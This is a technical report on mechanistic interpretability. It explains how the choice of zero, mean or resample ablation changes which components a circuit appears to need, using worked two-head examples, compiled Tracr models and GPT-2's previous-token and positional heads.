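# Supporting components outside a circuit: upstream positional information, zero ablation and mean ablation

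## Circuits, ablation and the components a circuit leaves out

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the components of a trained neural network compute its outputs. Much of this research involves looking for circuits. A circuit is a small part of the network that researchers believe produces one behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name. They usually test a proposed circuit by disabling the rest of the network, which is called ablation, and checking whether the behaviour survives.

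Suppose a team identifies an attention head (the unit of a language model that moves information between words) as part of a circuit, then runs the model with the output of everything outside the circuit set to zero. Sometimes the head stops working, even though its own weights haven't changed, because the zeros removed something it needed from a component outside the circuit. If the team instead replaces the outside outputs with suitable averages, the head may work almost as well as before. The circuit then fails one test and passes the other, and it isn't obvious which result to believe.

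### How components pass information along

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token position, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. The stream is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers, and does no processing of its own. A component "reads" the stream by multiplying it with a weight matrix, and "writes" by adding a vector back in. Each output stays in the stream, available to every later component, unless something cancels it.

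MLPs (multilayer perceptrons) and attention heads both write to the vector at each position. An MLP uses only the vector already at that position, while an attention head carries information from one position to another. Researchers label heads by layer and number, counting from zero, so "1.4" means layer 1, head 4.

At the start, the residual stream holds only the embedding, a vector that identifies the token. This vector is the same wherever the token appears in a text, so GPT-2, the OpenAI model that is standard in circuit research, adds a second learned vector for each position, called the positional embedding. Google's Gemma-2 instead uses rotary embeddings, which are applied when a head compares two positions and don't add absolute position to the content the head copies.

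Write $x_i$ for the stream at position $i$. Leaving out a scaling constant, an attention head computes a query, a key and a value at each position, and combines them as follows:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j$$

$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j(q_i \cdot k_j), \qquad h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} v_j$$

The queries and keys determine where the head attends, and the values determine what it copies from there. $A_{ij}$ is the share of the head's attention that goes from position $i$ to position $j$, and the shares add up to one. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two jobs are separable. This matters here because a head can attend to the wrong positions even when its ability to copy is intact.

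A previous-token head shows how. Such a head attends mainly to the token just before the current one, whatever the two words are. For that, the score $q_i \cdot k_j$ has to peak at $j = i-1$, which means that the head needs some signal about position on both sides of the comparison. It may take the signal straight from the positional embedding, or it may take it from an earlier component that has written position into the stream again in another form. Call that earlier component's output $u$ and everything else in the stream $r$, so that $x_i = u_i + r_i$. Because the stream is a sum, the score splits into parts:

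$$q_i \cdot k_j = u_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K u_j + (\text{terms that involve } r)$$

At the tenth token, the head can attend to its own position and the nine before it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first term contributes 5 at the previous token and 0 elsewhere, and that the remaining terms are the same at every position. The softmax then gives the previous token $e^5/(e^5+9)$, or about 94% of the attention. Setting $u$ to zero leaves $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$ unchanged but makes all ten scores equal, so each position gets 10% of the attention and the head copies an equal mix of the ten tokens.

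Suppose instead that someone replaces $u_i$ with its average at position $i$ over many prompts. If $u$ carried only position, the average equals the original and the head keeps its 94%. An average pooled over all positions would not help, since it puts one and the same vector everywhere and the scores go flat again. (Real models also rescale the stream before each read, a step called layer normalisation, so deleting one term changes the size of the others. The example ignores this.)

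### What a circuit claim is and how the keep-only test checks it

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) treats a model $M$ as a computational graph. Its nodes are terms of the computation, such as heads and neurons, and its edges are the interactions between them. A circuit $C$ is a subgraph of $M$ responsible for some behaviour, and the rest of the model is the circuit's complement.

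The component that wrote $u$ in the example is in the complement, but the circuit depends on it, even though its output does not vary with the answer. The literature has no settled name for such a component, so this report calls it a "supporting component" and calls a chain of them a "supporting sub-circuit". The closest published concept is perhaps the "extended support graph" of Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*. They separate a compact core circuit, which is enough to preserve the model's prediction, from a wider graph that also includes the surrounding parts that read, write and route. The two concepts overlap only partly, because the wider graph can also include components whose output varies.

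To test a circuit alone, researchers run the model on a normal prompt with the complement ablated. This is the keep-only test. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, write the ablated model as

$$F(x) = M(x \mid do(a = \tilde a)), \quad a \notin C$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $a$ is any internal activation outside the circuit, and $\tilde a$ is the value that replaces it. The $do$ notation comes from causal inference and means that the experimenter sets $a$ to $\tilde a$ and the model computes everything downstream from that value. The replacement can apply to every component that takes $a$ as input (node ablation) or to only one chosen component (edge ablation). Specifying $C$ determines which activations to replace, but not the value of $\tilde a$.

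The experimenter then measures how much of the behaviour is left, often using the logit difference. Logits are the scores a model gives to every possible next token, and the logit difference is the score for the right answer minus the score for a chosen wrong one. For "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it is the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". Wang and colleagues measured an average of 3.56 for GPT-2 small on sentences of this type, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. Anything that raises both scores equally cancels out. Experimenters usually want this, but it means the measure does not capture a circuit's contribution to getting the model to produce a name at all.

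Faithfulness is how closely the keep-only result matches the full model. Write $\Delta_M(x)$ for the full model's logit difference on prompt $x$, and $\Delta_F(x)$ for the ablated model's. Faithfulness is then the percentage of the first that the second recovers:

$$100 \cdot \Delta_F(x) \, / \, \Delta_M(x)$$

A score of 100 means that the circuit alone separates the two answers as well as the whole model does. Scores above 100 and below 0 both occur.

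Three replacement values are common. Zero ablation sets $\tilde a$ to a vector of zeros. Mean ablation sets it to the component's average output over a chosen set of prompts (the reference distribution). This average can be computed separately at each position or over all positions together. Resample ablation, also known as activation patching, sets $\tilde a$ to the component's output on another prompt.

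Even a strict definition of ablation does not settle which replacement to use. *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) defines a total ablation as one that changes only the component in question, holds the rest of the model fixed, and uses a replacement that carries no information about the input. A vector of zeros, a fixed average, and the component's output on a randomly drawn prompt all qualify, but the previous-token head in the example would behave quite differently under two of these.

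### The argument in premises

The puzzle rests on a short argument.

1. The components of a circuit read what earlier components have written, including earlier components outside the circuit.
2. Some of what they read is the same for every prompt of the task.
3. Methods that find circuits by comparing prompts cannot see what does not vary between the prompts.
4. Zero ablation deletes it all the same.
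5. So the result of a keep-only test depends on the replacement value as well as on the circuit.

Zero ablation deletes constant content by definition. In the terms of *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), it removes both a head's average output and its deviation from that average. Wang and colleagues called zero an arbitrary value because later components might rely on the average as a built-in offset. They offered this reliance only as a possible explanation for their noisy zero-ablation results.

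Comparing prompts also misses, almost by definition, any component that produces the same vector on both prompts, because swapping one vector for the other changes nothing downstream. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of comparing "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". This comparison finds components whose output depends on whether the prompt names Merkel or Biden, but misses any that only establish that the answer is a country.

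Patching experiments can miss important components whose output does not vary between the prompts being compared. Heimersheim and Janiak (2023), in *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer*, found two such components in a small model that predicts the next argument name in a Python function's docstring. They list head 0.2, a previous-token head, and head 0.4, which supplies positional information, as essential parts of the circuit that do not show up in their main patching experiments. Those experiments changed the argument names but kept the docstring's template fixed. They found head 0.2 by varying a token in the template, though they say they are less confident about its role than about the rest of the circuit. Whether a component's output varies therefore depends on the set of prompts, and a different contrast can reveal components that the first one missed.

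Every component in a circuit reads from a stream that contains all earlier outputs, so it *can* depend on any of them, but whether a given head does has to be measured. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports measurements for induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. These heads need previous-token heads upstream to mark each token with the one before it. Ablating eight previous-token heads in Pythia 1B, an open language model, reduced accuracy on a synthetic induction test from 4.05% to zero, while ablating a matched random set left it at 4.40%. In OLMo 1B, accuracy fell from 1.00% to zero. In a third model, OLMoE, it fell from 4.80% to 0.30%, but the random control also reduced it, to 1.30%. The effect was in the same direction in all three models, although accuracy started so low that it could not fall far. The results also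 show only that induction heads depend on earlier heads. A previous-token head in this role passes on *which* token came before, and that differs from prompt to prompt.

The premise that the content is constant depends most on evidence, and it has to hold for the particular task and model. Position is the natural candidate for such content, at least where the prompts share a template so that the same position plays the same role in each. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) reports five heads in layers 1 and 2 of GPT-2 small that write a second code for position, mostly in directions that the positional embedding does not use. Removing this code while leaving the original embedding untouched raised the model's loss on ordinary text by 0.0117 nats (the unit of loss), compared with 0.0003 for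 removing the same directions from other layer-1 heads.

So later components do use the rewritten positional code, and the embedding does not make up for its absence. Zeroing the heads outside the circuit therefore removes some positional information even when the embeddings are left intact. However, the rise in loss is small in absolute terms and is an average over general text, so it doesn't show that any particular circuit would fail. The finding also doesn't carry over to every model, since Adler and colleagues saw no such early cluster in Gemma-2, which uses rotary embeddings.

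The choice of replacement value can change which components a circuit needs, but how much it matters in a given case is an empirical question. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer compiled from a program, so its algorithm was known exactly. At each position, the model outputs the share of preceding characters that are "x". One connection runs from the input to the only attention head in use, and the model uses it only for positional information. Resample ablation replaces the connection's value with its value on another prompt, which carries the same positional information, so a circuit can omit the connection. Zero ablation removes that information, so the circuit fails without the connection. Both answers are correct, and Miller and colleagues conclude that the best circuit for a set of prompts is undefined until someone specifies the ablation.

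Results are messier in models that were not compiled from a program. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that zero ablation and resampling give completely conflicting results for the same neurons. *FlyHack* (2026) tested vision models whose wiring follows that of a fly's brain, to see whether a small set of connections, with all others ablated, could reproduce a model's reading of motion on at least six of eight clips. When the other connections were set to zero, a step-by-step search found no adequate set of up to 60 connections in any of ten models. When they were set to their average for the same stimulus, the search succeeded in 16 of 20 cases, using a median of 4.5 connections.

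Only 3 of the small sets contained any path from the light-sensitive cells to the output, so their size doesn't show that zero ablation was too harsh or that the averages revealed the true circuit. The averages came from the stimulus being tested and carried the answer to the output without going through the circuit. By Li and Janson's standard this was only a partial ablation, because the replacement values still depended on the input.

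## Choosing what to put in place of an ablated component

The fly-vision result depended on what the averages still contained. Before ablating a component, a tester can split its output into parts and check which ones any given replacement value preserves.

Take a component outside the circuit, such as an attention head, and write $a(x,p)$ for the vector it adds to the residual stream at position $p$ on prompt $x$. Test prompts often come from a handful of sentence templates with slots for the words that change, so let $s$ stand for the template behind $x$. The output then splits into four parts:

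$$a(x,p) = m + b_p + c_{s,p} + r(x,p)$$

- $m$ is the component's average output over every prompt and position in the reference distribution.
- $b_p$ depends only on position. It is the average at position $p$ over all the prompts, minus $m$.
- $c_{s,p}$ depends on the template as well. It is the average at position $p$ over the prompts that share template $s$, minus $m + b_p$.
- $r(x,p)$ is the remainder, which belongs to the individual prompt.

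In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the second "John" is the tenth token, counting the comma. For a head that deals with names, $b_{10}$ might encode that the token is the tenth, $c_{s,10}$ that this template repeats a name there, and $r$ that the name is John.

Real components may not divide this neatly. The parts are averages and differences between averages, so they depend on the reference distribution. If every prompt shares one template, $c_{s,p}$ is zero and $b_p$ includes everything the template holds constant at that position, sometimes even the word itself. "Positional" here means whatever tends to be the same at position $p$, which can be more than an encoding of the number $p$.

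Earlier work splits the whole residual stream in similar ways. Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, split the stream at a given layer into an overall mean, a positional part, a part for the individual text and a remainder, and compare this to a two-way analysis of variance. The text part is an average over all positions in one text, so it reflects what that text is about. A template part is narrower, because it holds only what all prompts built on the same template share. *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* (2024) uses only a mean, a positional offset and a "semantic" vector for everything else.

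Song and Zhong also measured the size of the positional part relative to the stream with its overall mean subtracted. On a scale from 0 to 1, it averaged 0.84 across layers in GPT-2 on web text and 0.76 on Wikipedia text. In Llama 2, which uses rotary embeddings, it was between 0.07 and 0.21. The scale compares the two along their strongest directions, so 0.84 doesn't mean that position makes up 84% of the stream. In more than 43% of GPT-2's heads, the part of the attention score that comes from position alone peaked at the current token for over 80% of positions. These figures suggest that ablation can delete a good deal of positional content in GPT-2, and probably less in a model like Llama 2, but they don't describe single components, and a given circuit may not need that content.

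### What each replacement keeps

The table shows what happens to the four parts under the common replacement values.

| Replacement | Overall mean $m$ | Position $b_p$ | Template $c_{s,p}$ | Remainder $r(x,p)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | removed | removed | removed | removed |
| Mean pooled over positions and prompts | kept | removed | removed | removed |
| Mean per position | kept | kept | removed | removed |
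| Mean per position and template | kept | kept | kept | removed |
| Output on another prompt $x'$ with the same template | kept | kept | kept | becomes $r(x',p)$ |

If $x'$ has a different template, resampling swaps the template part too.

Three of the five rows are called "mean ablation". The pooled mean removes everything that distinguishes one position from another, while the mean per position and template removes only what distinguishes one prompt from another of the same form. If a methods section reports "mean ablation" without saying how the experimenter took the average, readers can't tell which of these tests the circuit passed.

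### A constructed example with two heads

In this invented example, every prompt has four tokens. An upstream head U, which is outside the circuit, writes a distinct code $e_p$ at each position $p$. The codes are orthogonal unit vectors. U writes the same four codes on every prompt, so its output is exactly $m + b_p$.

A circuit head D reads position only from U, and nothing else affects its attention. Write $B = W_Q^\top W_K$ for the matrix that turns two codes into an attention score. D's weights are such that

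$$e_i^\top B\, e_j = \begin{cases} 5 & \text{if } j = i-1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

D is therefore a previous-token head. At position 4 its scores for positions 1 to 4 are 0, 0, 5 and 0, and its attention on position 3 is

$$\frac{e^5}{e^5 + 3} \approx 0.98$$

(In this fraction $e$ is the ordinary constant, 2.718.) Now ablate U in three ways and leave D untouched.

The first two ablations turn out as they did for the earlier previous-token head. Replacing U's output with zeros lowers the attention on position 3 to 0.25. Replacing it with its mean at each position leaves the attention at 0.98, because each code equals its own average.

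Replacing U's output with its mean pooled over positions gives every position the same vector, $\bar e = (e_1 + e_2 + e_3 + e_4)/4$. The score between any two positions is then $\bar e^\top B\, \bar e = 15/16$. The softmax depends only on differences between scores, so these equal scores have the same effect as scores of zero. D's attention on position 3 is again 0.25, and the pooled mean harms D's attention exactly as much as zero ablation does.

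Suppose also that token 3 holds the right answer, D copies each token in proportion to its attention, and the other three tokens favour neither answer. The logit difference is then proportional to the attention on position 3. In a keep-only test, the circuit {D} has a faithfulness of 100% with the per-position mean, but about 26% (0.25 divided by 0.98) with either zeros or the pooled mean. Two teams could therefore both report mean ablation of the same circuit in the same model, with one finding 100% and the other 26%.

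### Why the prompts have to line up

A separate average for each position is not always enough. In a modified version of the example, U counts from the start of the sentence, and half of the reference prompts open with an extra token such as "So". In those prompts, the extra token gets a fifth code, $e_0$, and every other code moves one position later, so position 2 gets $e_1$ and position 3 gets $e_2$. The test prompt has no extra token.

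U's mean at position $p$ is now a blend, $(e_p + e_{p-1})/2$. Working through the products, D's scores at position 4 are 0, 1.25, 2.5 and 1.25, and the attention on position 3 is

$$\frac{e^{2.5}}{e^{2.5} + 2e^{1.25} + 1} \approx 0.60$$

Averaging per position preserves only part of the support. If the experimenter averages the two kinds of prompt separately and uses the average that matches the test prompt, the attention returns to 0.98.

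Mean ablation preserves upstream positional information only if the experimenter averages activations separately at each position and the prompts are aligned so that a given position plays the same role in all of them.

Wang and colleagues took both precautions in their study of indirect objects. Their circuit consists of pairs of a head and a token position, so the same head can be inside the circuit at one position and outside it at another. They built their sentences from 15 templates. Because the grammatical role of a position varies between templates, they averaged each head's output at each position separately for each template, using sentences with three unrelated names. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) argues more generally for keeping positions separate, because the circuit at one position may be quite different from the circuit at another. That argument concerns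 which components belong to a circuit rather than what should replace the others, but in both cases pooling over positions hides the differences between them.

Ordinary text doesn't follow a template, so tokens at the same position can have different grammatical roles. Averaging a component's output at each position over a large sample of web pages keeps information about position, such as being the tenth token, but loses information about grammatical role, such as being the second noun of a clause. For a supporting component that tracks sentence structure, this average may be little better than one pooled over all positions.

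### What resampling brings in

Resampling has a different effect in the misaligned example. Suppose the experimenter replaces U's outputs with those from one prompt that starts with "So". Positions 1 to 4 then hold $e_0$, $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$. D compares $e_3$ at position 4 with $e_2$ at position 3, which match, so it gives position 3 its usual 0.98. The codes are all one step late, but they are still consistent with one another. Averaging two codes loses this consistency because it produces a vector that U never writes.

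There is an argument along these lines in the literature. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, prefer resampling, and they cite Chan and colleagues for the claim that zeros and means both push a model too far from the activations it could actually have. Miller and colleagues see it differently and group means with resampling, as values that keep a model closer to its usual range. Both views seem right for some prompts. When the prompts are aligned and a component's output barely varies, its average is almost identical to any one of its outputs. When they are misaligned, the average may resemble none of them. (An experimenter can also drop averaging altogether and search for the constant that does the least damage, as Li and Janson do in optimal ablation.)

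As the last column of the table shows, the drawback of resampling is that it replaces the original prompt's remainder with another prompt's, which can carry an answer. Miller and colleagues show this with a circuit in Pythia 2.8B that recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. When they replaced the whole model's activations with averages, the model picked the right sport about a third of the time, as random guessing would. When they instead used activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, accuracy fell to 0%, because those activations carried information about the other sport. A below-chance score in a resampling test therefore doesn't show that the circuit itself favours wrong answers.

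Means and resampled values are really two ends of one scale. Suppose the replacement is an average over $n$ randomly drawn prompts that share the test prompt's template, taken per position. Let $R$ be the average squared length of the remainder. The expected squared distance between the original output and its replacement is then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert a - \tilde a \rVert^2 = \left(1 + \frac{1}{n}\right) R$$

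Resampling is the case $n = 1$, with a distance of $2R$. As $n$ grows, the distance falls towards $R$, which comes only from losing the original remainder. An average over a few prompts still contains a trace of those prompts. According to Miller and colleagues, Wang and colleagues used around seven per template, so the trace would be about a seventh of $R$. Miller and colleagues also found that the measured faithfulness of the indirect-object circuit rose steadily as they averaged over more prompts. We would expect this if the traces had been pushing the model towards particular wrong names, although the trend alone doesn't prove it.

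The formula measures only how far a replacement moves the output. Resampling moves it further than a mean does but may still disturb later components less, as in the misaligned example.

### A check on a model whose algorithm is known

Nobody knows for certain which components of a trained model carry only position, a problem that compiled models avoid. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, with no training. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. An operation on one token at a time becomes an MLP, and a "select" followed by an "aggregate" becomes an attention head. The select determines which positions to attend to, and the aggregate averages some value over them. Every program starts from two built-in inputs, the tokens and their position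 numbers. The compiler gives each variable its own directions in the residual stream and leaves out layer normalisation, so neither overlap between variables nor rescaling complicates an ablation.

X-Proportion (`frac_prevs` in Lindner et al.) is the compiled model from earlier that computes the share of "x" characters up to each position. For the input y, x, z, x, w, it outputs 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5 and 0.4. The model has two layers with one attention head each, but the first attention layer and the second MLP do nothing. That leaves four nodes: the input, MLP 0, head 1.0 and the output.

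MLP 0 reads each token and writes a 1 if it is an "x" and a 0 if it isn't. Head 1.0 then averages these marks over all positions up to the current one. The head gets the marks through its edge from MLP 0. Its edge from the input supplies only the position codes, which determine where it attends. In the constructed example, U supplied position to D in the same way.

Miller and colleagues' circuit therefore needs the edge under zero ablation but not under resampling. Of the four parts, the head uses only the position code $b_p$ from this edge, which zero ablation removes and resampling preserves. For example, if resampling replaces the edge's value on y, x, z, x, w with its value on z, w, w, y, x, the tokens differ but the position codes are the same.

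### Why three search algorithms seemed to fail

Conmy and colleagues had already used X-Proportion, together with a compiled model called Reverse that reverses a list, to see whether algorithms can find circuits without human help. They tested three:

- ACDC, their own method, works backwards from the output. It replaces the value on one edge at a time and permanently removes the edge if the model's output changes by less than a set threshold.
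- Subnetwork Probing learns a mask over the model's components by gradient descent, and balances accuracy against the number of components it keeps.
- HISP (Head Importance Score for Pruning) uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters and keeps the highest-scoring ones.

Each algorithm has a setting that controls the circuit's size. Conmy and colleagues varied this setting, compared each resulting circuit with a list of the correct edges, and summarised the comparisons as an area under a curve. An area of 1 means the algorithm can find all the correct edges before it includes any wrong one. They drew the curves pessimistically, so an algorithm that can't separate correct edges from wrong ones may score well below one half.

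Their scores for correct edges, with resampled values and with zeros, were as follows.

| Algorithm | X-Proportion, resampled | X-Proportion, zeros | Reverse, resampled | Reverse, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.679 | 1.000 | 0.200 | 1.000 |
| Subnetwork Probing | 0.525 | 0.829 | 0.193 | 0.801 |
| HISP | 0.679 | 0.679 | 0.577 | 0.577 |

With resampled values, the study's default, all three algorithms did poorly on very simple transformers. Miller and colleagues traced this to the list of correct edges, which contained the edges the model needs under zero ablation, while the algorithms searched using resampling. Resampling an edge that carries only positional information has no effect, so ACDC removes that edge at any threshold above zero. This is correct under resampling, but it is scored as a mistake because the edge is on the list.

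A simplified example shows how much this can lower a score. If the key lists four edges, and an algorithm finds three of them without error but can't distinguish the fourth from the useless ones, it scores 0.75 on a pessimistic curve, and no improvement to the algorithm would raise that.

Subnetwork Probing and HISP were also at a disadvantage because they scored whole components, while the answer key listed edges between components. To get edges from these scores, Conmy and colleagues included every edge between two high-scoring components. But two components can each be important even if the edge between them isn't, so in some cases these algorithms couldn't have ranked the edges correctly.

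Miller and colleagues revised the ground-truth circuits to contain the edges that each model needs under resampling, and changed Subnetwork Probing and HISP to score edges. All three algorithms then recovered the circuits perfectly in both models.

Two of the algorithms changed in two ways at once, so their improvement can't be credited to the ablation alone. ACDC's improvement is easier to interpret because it had worked with edges from the start. Conmy and colleagues' table also supports the explanation. When they kept the zero-ablation key and switched the search to zeros, ACDC went from 0.679 and 0.200 to 1.000 on both models. Changing the search to fit the key therefore worked as well as changing the key to fit the search. Subnetwork Probing with zeros also reached 1.000 on both models when Conmy and colleagues scored it on components instead of edges, which suggests that the mismatch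 between components and edges caused most of its remaining shortfall.

Conmy and colleagues report that for the compiled models they randomised the positional embeddings in the corrupted prompts, because otherwise the search missed every component that depends only on position. If they did this in the runs behind the table, position was not constant and resampling should have shown that the edge into head 1.0 matters, but ACDC scored only 0.679. Miller and colleagues' explanation works best if position stayed fixed in those runs, and it is unclear from the published description whether it did.

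Conmy and colleagues noticed that a search using resampling misses components that depend only on position, while one using zero ablation finds them. Miller and colleagues explained why, and concluded more generally that whoever defines a circuit has to decide whether working out positions is part of the task. If it is, search results should be checked against the zero-ablation circuit; otherwise, they should be checked against the resampling circuit.

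### The same mismatch in language models

If scores fall when the search and the reference circuit rely on different ablation methods, they should also fall when those methods are reversed. Researchers had found the reference circuits for the language tasks in Conmy and colleagues' study mostly with patching and mean ablation, so here a search with zero ablation is the mismatch. ACDC's score fell from 0.869 with resampled values to 0.539 with zeros on the indirect object task, from 0.853 to 0.701 on a task about comparing years, and from 0.982 to 0.906 on the Python docstring task.

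This is weaker evidence than the compiled models give, because zeros may do more to a trained model than remove constant information. Most activations in a compiled model are already zero, so zero is a fairly ordinary value for a component. In GPT-2, later layers may never have received a zero from that component during training, and that alone could make a search go wrong.

The docstring task also shows that answer keys within one study can follow different rules. Heimersheim and Janiak had added heads 0.2 and 0.4 to their circuit by hand. Conmy and colleagues left both out of their answer key because the heads are "not actually relevant under the docstring distribution". This reason follows the resampling standard, which would also have excluded the edge from the input to head 1.0 from the answer key for X-Proportion.

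*CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, treats the choice of replacement value as an unresolved problem. It reports several different checks instead of a single faithfulness score, because switching between zeros, means and resampled values can reverse the ranking of search methods.

### Later models with known circuits

Compiled models differ from trained ones in ways that matter for ablation. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that most weights in compiled models are zero, and that these models use only a small portion of their activations for the task. The researchers therefore trained 86 transformers to follow known circuits, 85 from Tracr programs and one from a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit. The trained models have weights much more like those of ordinary networks.

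Their training method swaps activations between prompts. When the swap affects a component inside the circuit, the model's output has to change in the way the known algorithm predicts. When it affects a component $a$ outside the circuit, the output has to stay correct for the original prompt, so training minimises

$$\text{Loss}\big(y_x,\; M(x \mid do(a = a(x')))\big), \quad a \notin C$$

where $y_x$ is the correct output for prompt $x$, and $x'$ is the prompt that supplies the swapped activation. This penalises a component outside the circuit if the part of its output that varies between prompts affects the answer. It puts no such pressure on $m$ or $b_p$, which are the same before and after the swap. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge this: components outside the circuit "can still contribute to the output in a constant way".

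The 16 main models in this collection were trained until swaps outside the circuit never changed the output on the validation data. Such a model could still contain a head outside the circuit, like U, that supplies the circuit with positional information. The circuits are therefore ground truth for resampling ablation. If a search using zero ablation finds extra components in one of these models, it isn't necessarily wrong, because those components may provide constant support that the training allowed.

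Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, added eight models of this kind and used the enlarged collection to test newer search methods. One is a neural network that learns from models with known circuits and then predicts the circuits of unseen models. In the test, edges outside a proposed circuit carry their values from a corrupted prompt, as they did when Gupta and colleagues trained the models. On 16 models held back for testing, the median area was 0.946 for this method and 0.950 for another that fits a separate predictor to each model. Scores this high on trained models are encouraging, and fit the idea that search works when training and search use the same ablation. But Tan and colleagues didn't set out to compare matched with mismatched ablations, and the results don't show how the same circuits would perform under zero ablation. They also say that,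 to their knowledge, there is no established way to obtain a provably correct circuit for a real-world transformer.

A more recent testbed does use zeros, in a setting where they are less arbitrary. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer language model on children's stories in which each MLP has 8,192 neurons, but only eight can be active at a time. Nearly all neurons are at zero nearly all the time, so setting one more to zero gives it a value it usually has anyway. (Setting thousands of them to zero together is less natural, because a layer may end up with fewer than eight active neurons.)

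For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", a circuit of 11 MLP neurons kept 95% of the probability that the full model gives to "eat" when all other MLP neurons were set to zero. For 14 of 15 further prompts, a circuit of at most 50 neurons reached the same level. These keep-only tests with zero ablation leave the attention heads running at every layer, so any positional information the heads supply is still there. The results are therefore weak evidence that constant support matters little.

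## What upstream components supply to a circuit

The attention heads that Korznikov and colleagues left running may pass on positional information in more than one way. A head in GPT-2 can get this information directly from the input embeddings, from earlier heads that rewrite it, or from the causal mask, the rule that a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. Zeroing the components outside the circuit removes different information depending on which of these sources the circuit uses.

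### How GPT-2's previous-token heads find the previous token

Wang and colleagues left GPT-2 small's 1,024 positional embeddings unchanged in all their experiments. A head that reads position only from these embeddings therefore keeps all its positional information when the other components outside the circuit are zero-ablated.

The model's main previous-token heads don't seem to rely on positional embeddings alone. In informal experiments, the experimenter averaged the positional embeddings in groups of ten, so that ten neighbouring positions shared one vector. A head using only these embeddings could no longer have identified the previous token, yet the model's output and the attention of heads 2.2, 3.3 and 4.11 barely changed. Performance started to break down only with groups of about 50 or 100.

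The experimenter then left the embeddings intact and, at every fifth position, stopped the heads in layers 0 to 3 from attending to the preceding token. This disrupted head 4.11's attention, so head 4.11 must depend on something earlier heads write.

To find out what positional information the early layers add, the experimenter gave the model a single word repeated 1,024 times and subtracted the mean from the residual stream. The remainder at each position hardly depended on the word chosen, and it formed a positional code different from the positional embeddings. Averaging this second code in groups of ten just before layer 2 badly damaged head 2.2, which had still worked well with averaged positional embeddings.

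Head 2.2 uses the code indirectly. Its attention scores rise towards later positions, and the causal mask excludes everything after the current token. The current token would therefore score highest, but the head also gives a low score to any token that matches the current one, so the previous token scores highest instead. When the same token occurs twice in a row, this penalty applies to both copies, which explains why the head tends to miss the previous token in such cases.

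Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tenth token's attention scores rise by 1 per position, with a penalty of 4 where the token matches itself. The preceding token then gets 61% of the attention. If an ablation removes the rise but not the penalty, each of the nine earlier tokens gets 11%.

Head 4.11 is much more precise than head 3.3. It gives the previous token about a hundred times as much attention as all other tokens combined, while head 3.3 gives it about twice as much. Averaging the second code just before layer 4 hardly affects head 4.11, which seems to combine the outputs of six earlier, less precise previous-token heads (1.0, 2.2, 2.4, 3.2, 3.3 and 3.7). Wang and colleagues' circuit includes only 2.2 and 4.11 as previous-token heads, so the other five earlier heads are candidates for a supporting sub-circuit.

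Whether they are one depends on what they pass to head 4.11, which the experiments leave open. They might write a tag for the previous position, which is the same on every prompt, or a copy of the previous token, which varies. Zero ablation would remove either signal, but mean ablation with a separate mean for each position would preserve only the tag. There is also some redundancy. Redirecting head 4.11 to the wrong token made little difference to the model's prediction until the experimenter also doubled the head's output. This may be because later components also read the less precise heads directly.

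### Heads that write position again

Adler and colleagues instead searched the same early layers for heads whose output is mostly positional. They took each head's output, subtracted its average for the current token, and measured how much of the remaining variance a smooth function of position could explain. This share was between 90% and 99% for heads 1.2, 1.3, 1.8, 1.10 and 2.7. These are the five heads behind the rewritten positional code described earlier, and they come close to the invented head U.

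Three of the five (1.3, 1.8 and 2.7) attend mainly to a marker at the start of the text. The marker supplies the same vector wherever the reader of it stands, so it is not obvious how these heads could write anything about position. They do it through the *amount* of attention. Writing $a(p)$ for the share of attention that position $p$ gives to the marker, and $v_0$ for the vector the head copies from it, the head's output is

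$$h_p = a(p)\, v_0 + (\text{contributions from other tokens})$$

The share $a(p)$ changes smoothly with position, and the positional embedding at $p$ predicts it with an $R^2$ between 0.91 and 0.996. Adler and colleagues describe these heads in the main text as moving the position of the token they attend to, but in the appendix they say that the heads re-encode the position of the current token. The appendix description fits the measurements better, since the marker's position never changes.

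Ten directions contain 99.8% of the variance in the positional embeddings, but only 0.2% to 18.8% of the variance in what each of the five heads writes about position. This seems to conflict with the repeated-word experiments, where the main directions of the two codes were only 8 to 10 degrees apart. The results could both be right, because those experiments measured the whole stream, which still contains the original embedding, on very artificial text, while Adler and colleagues measured single heads on web pages.

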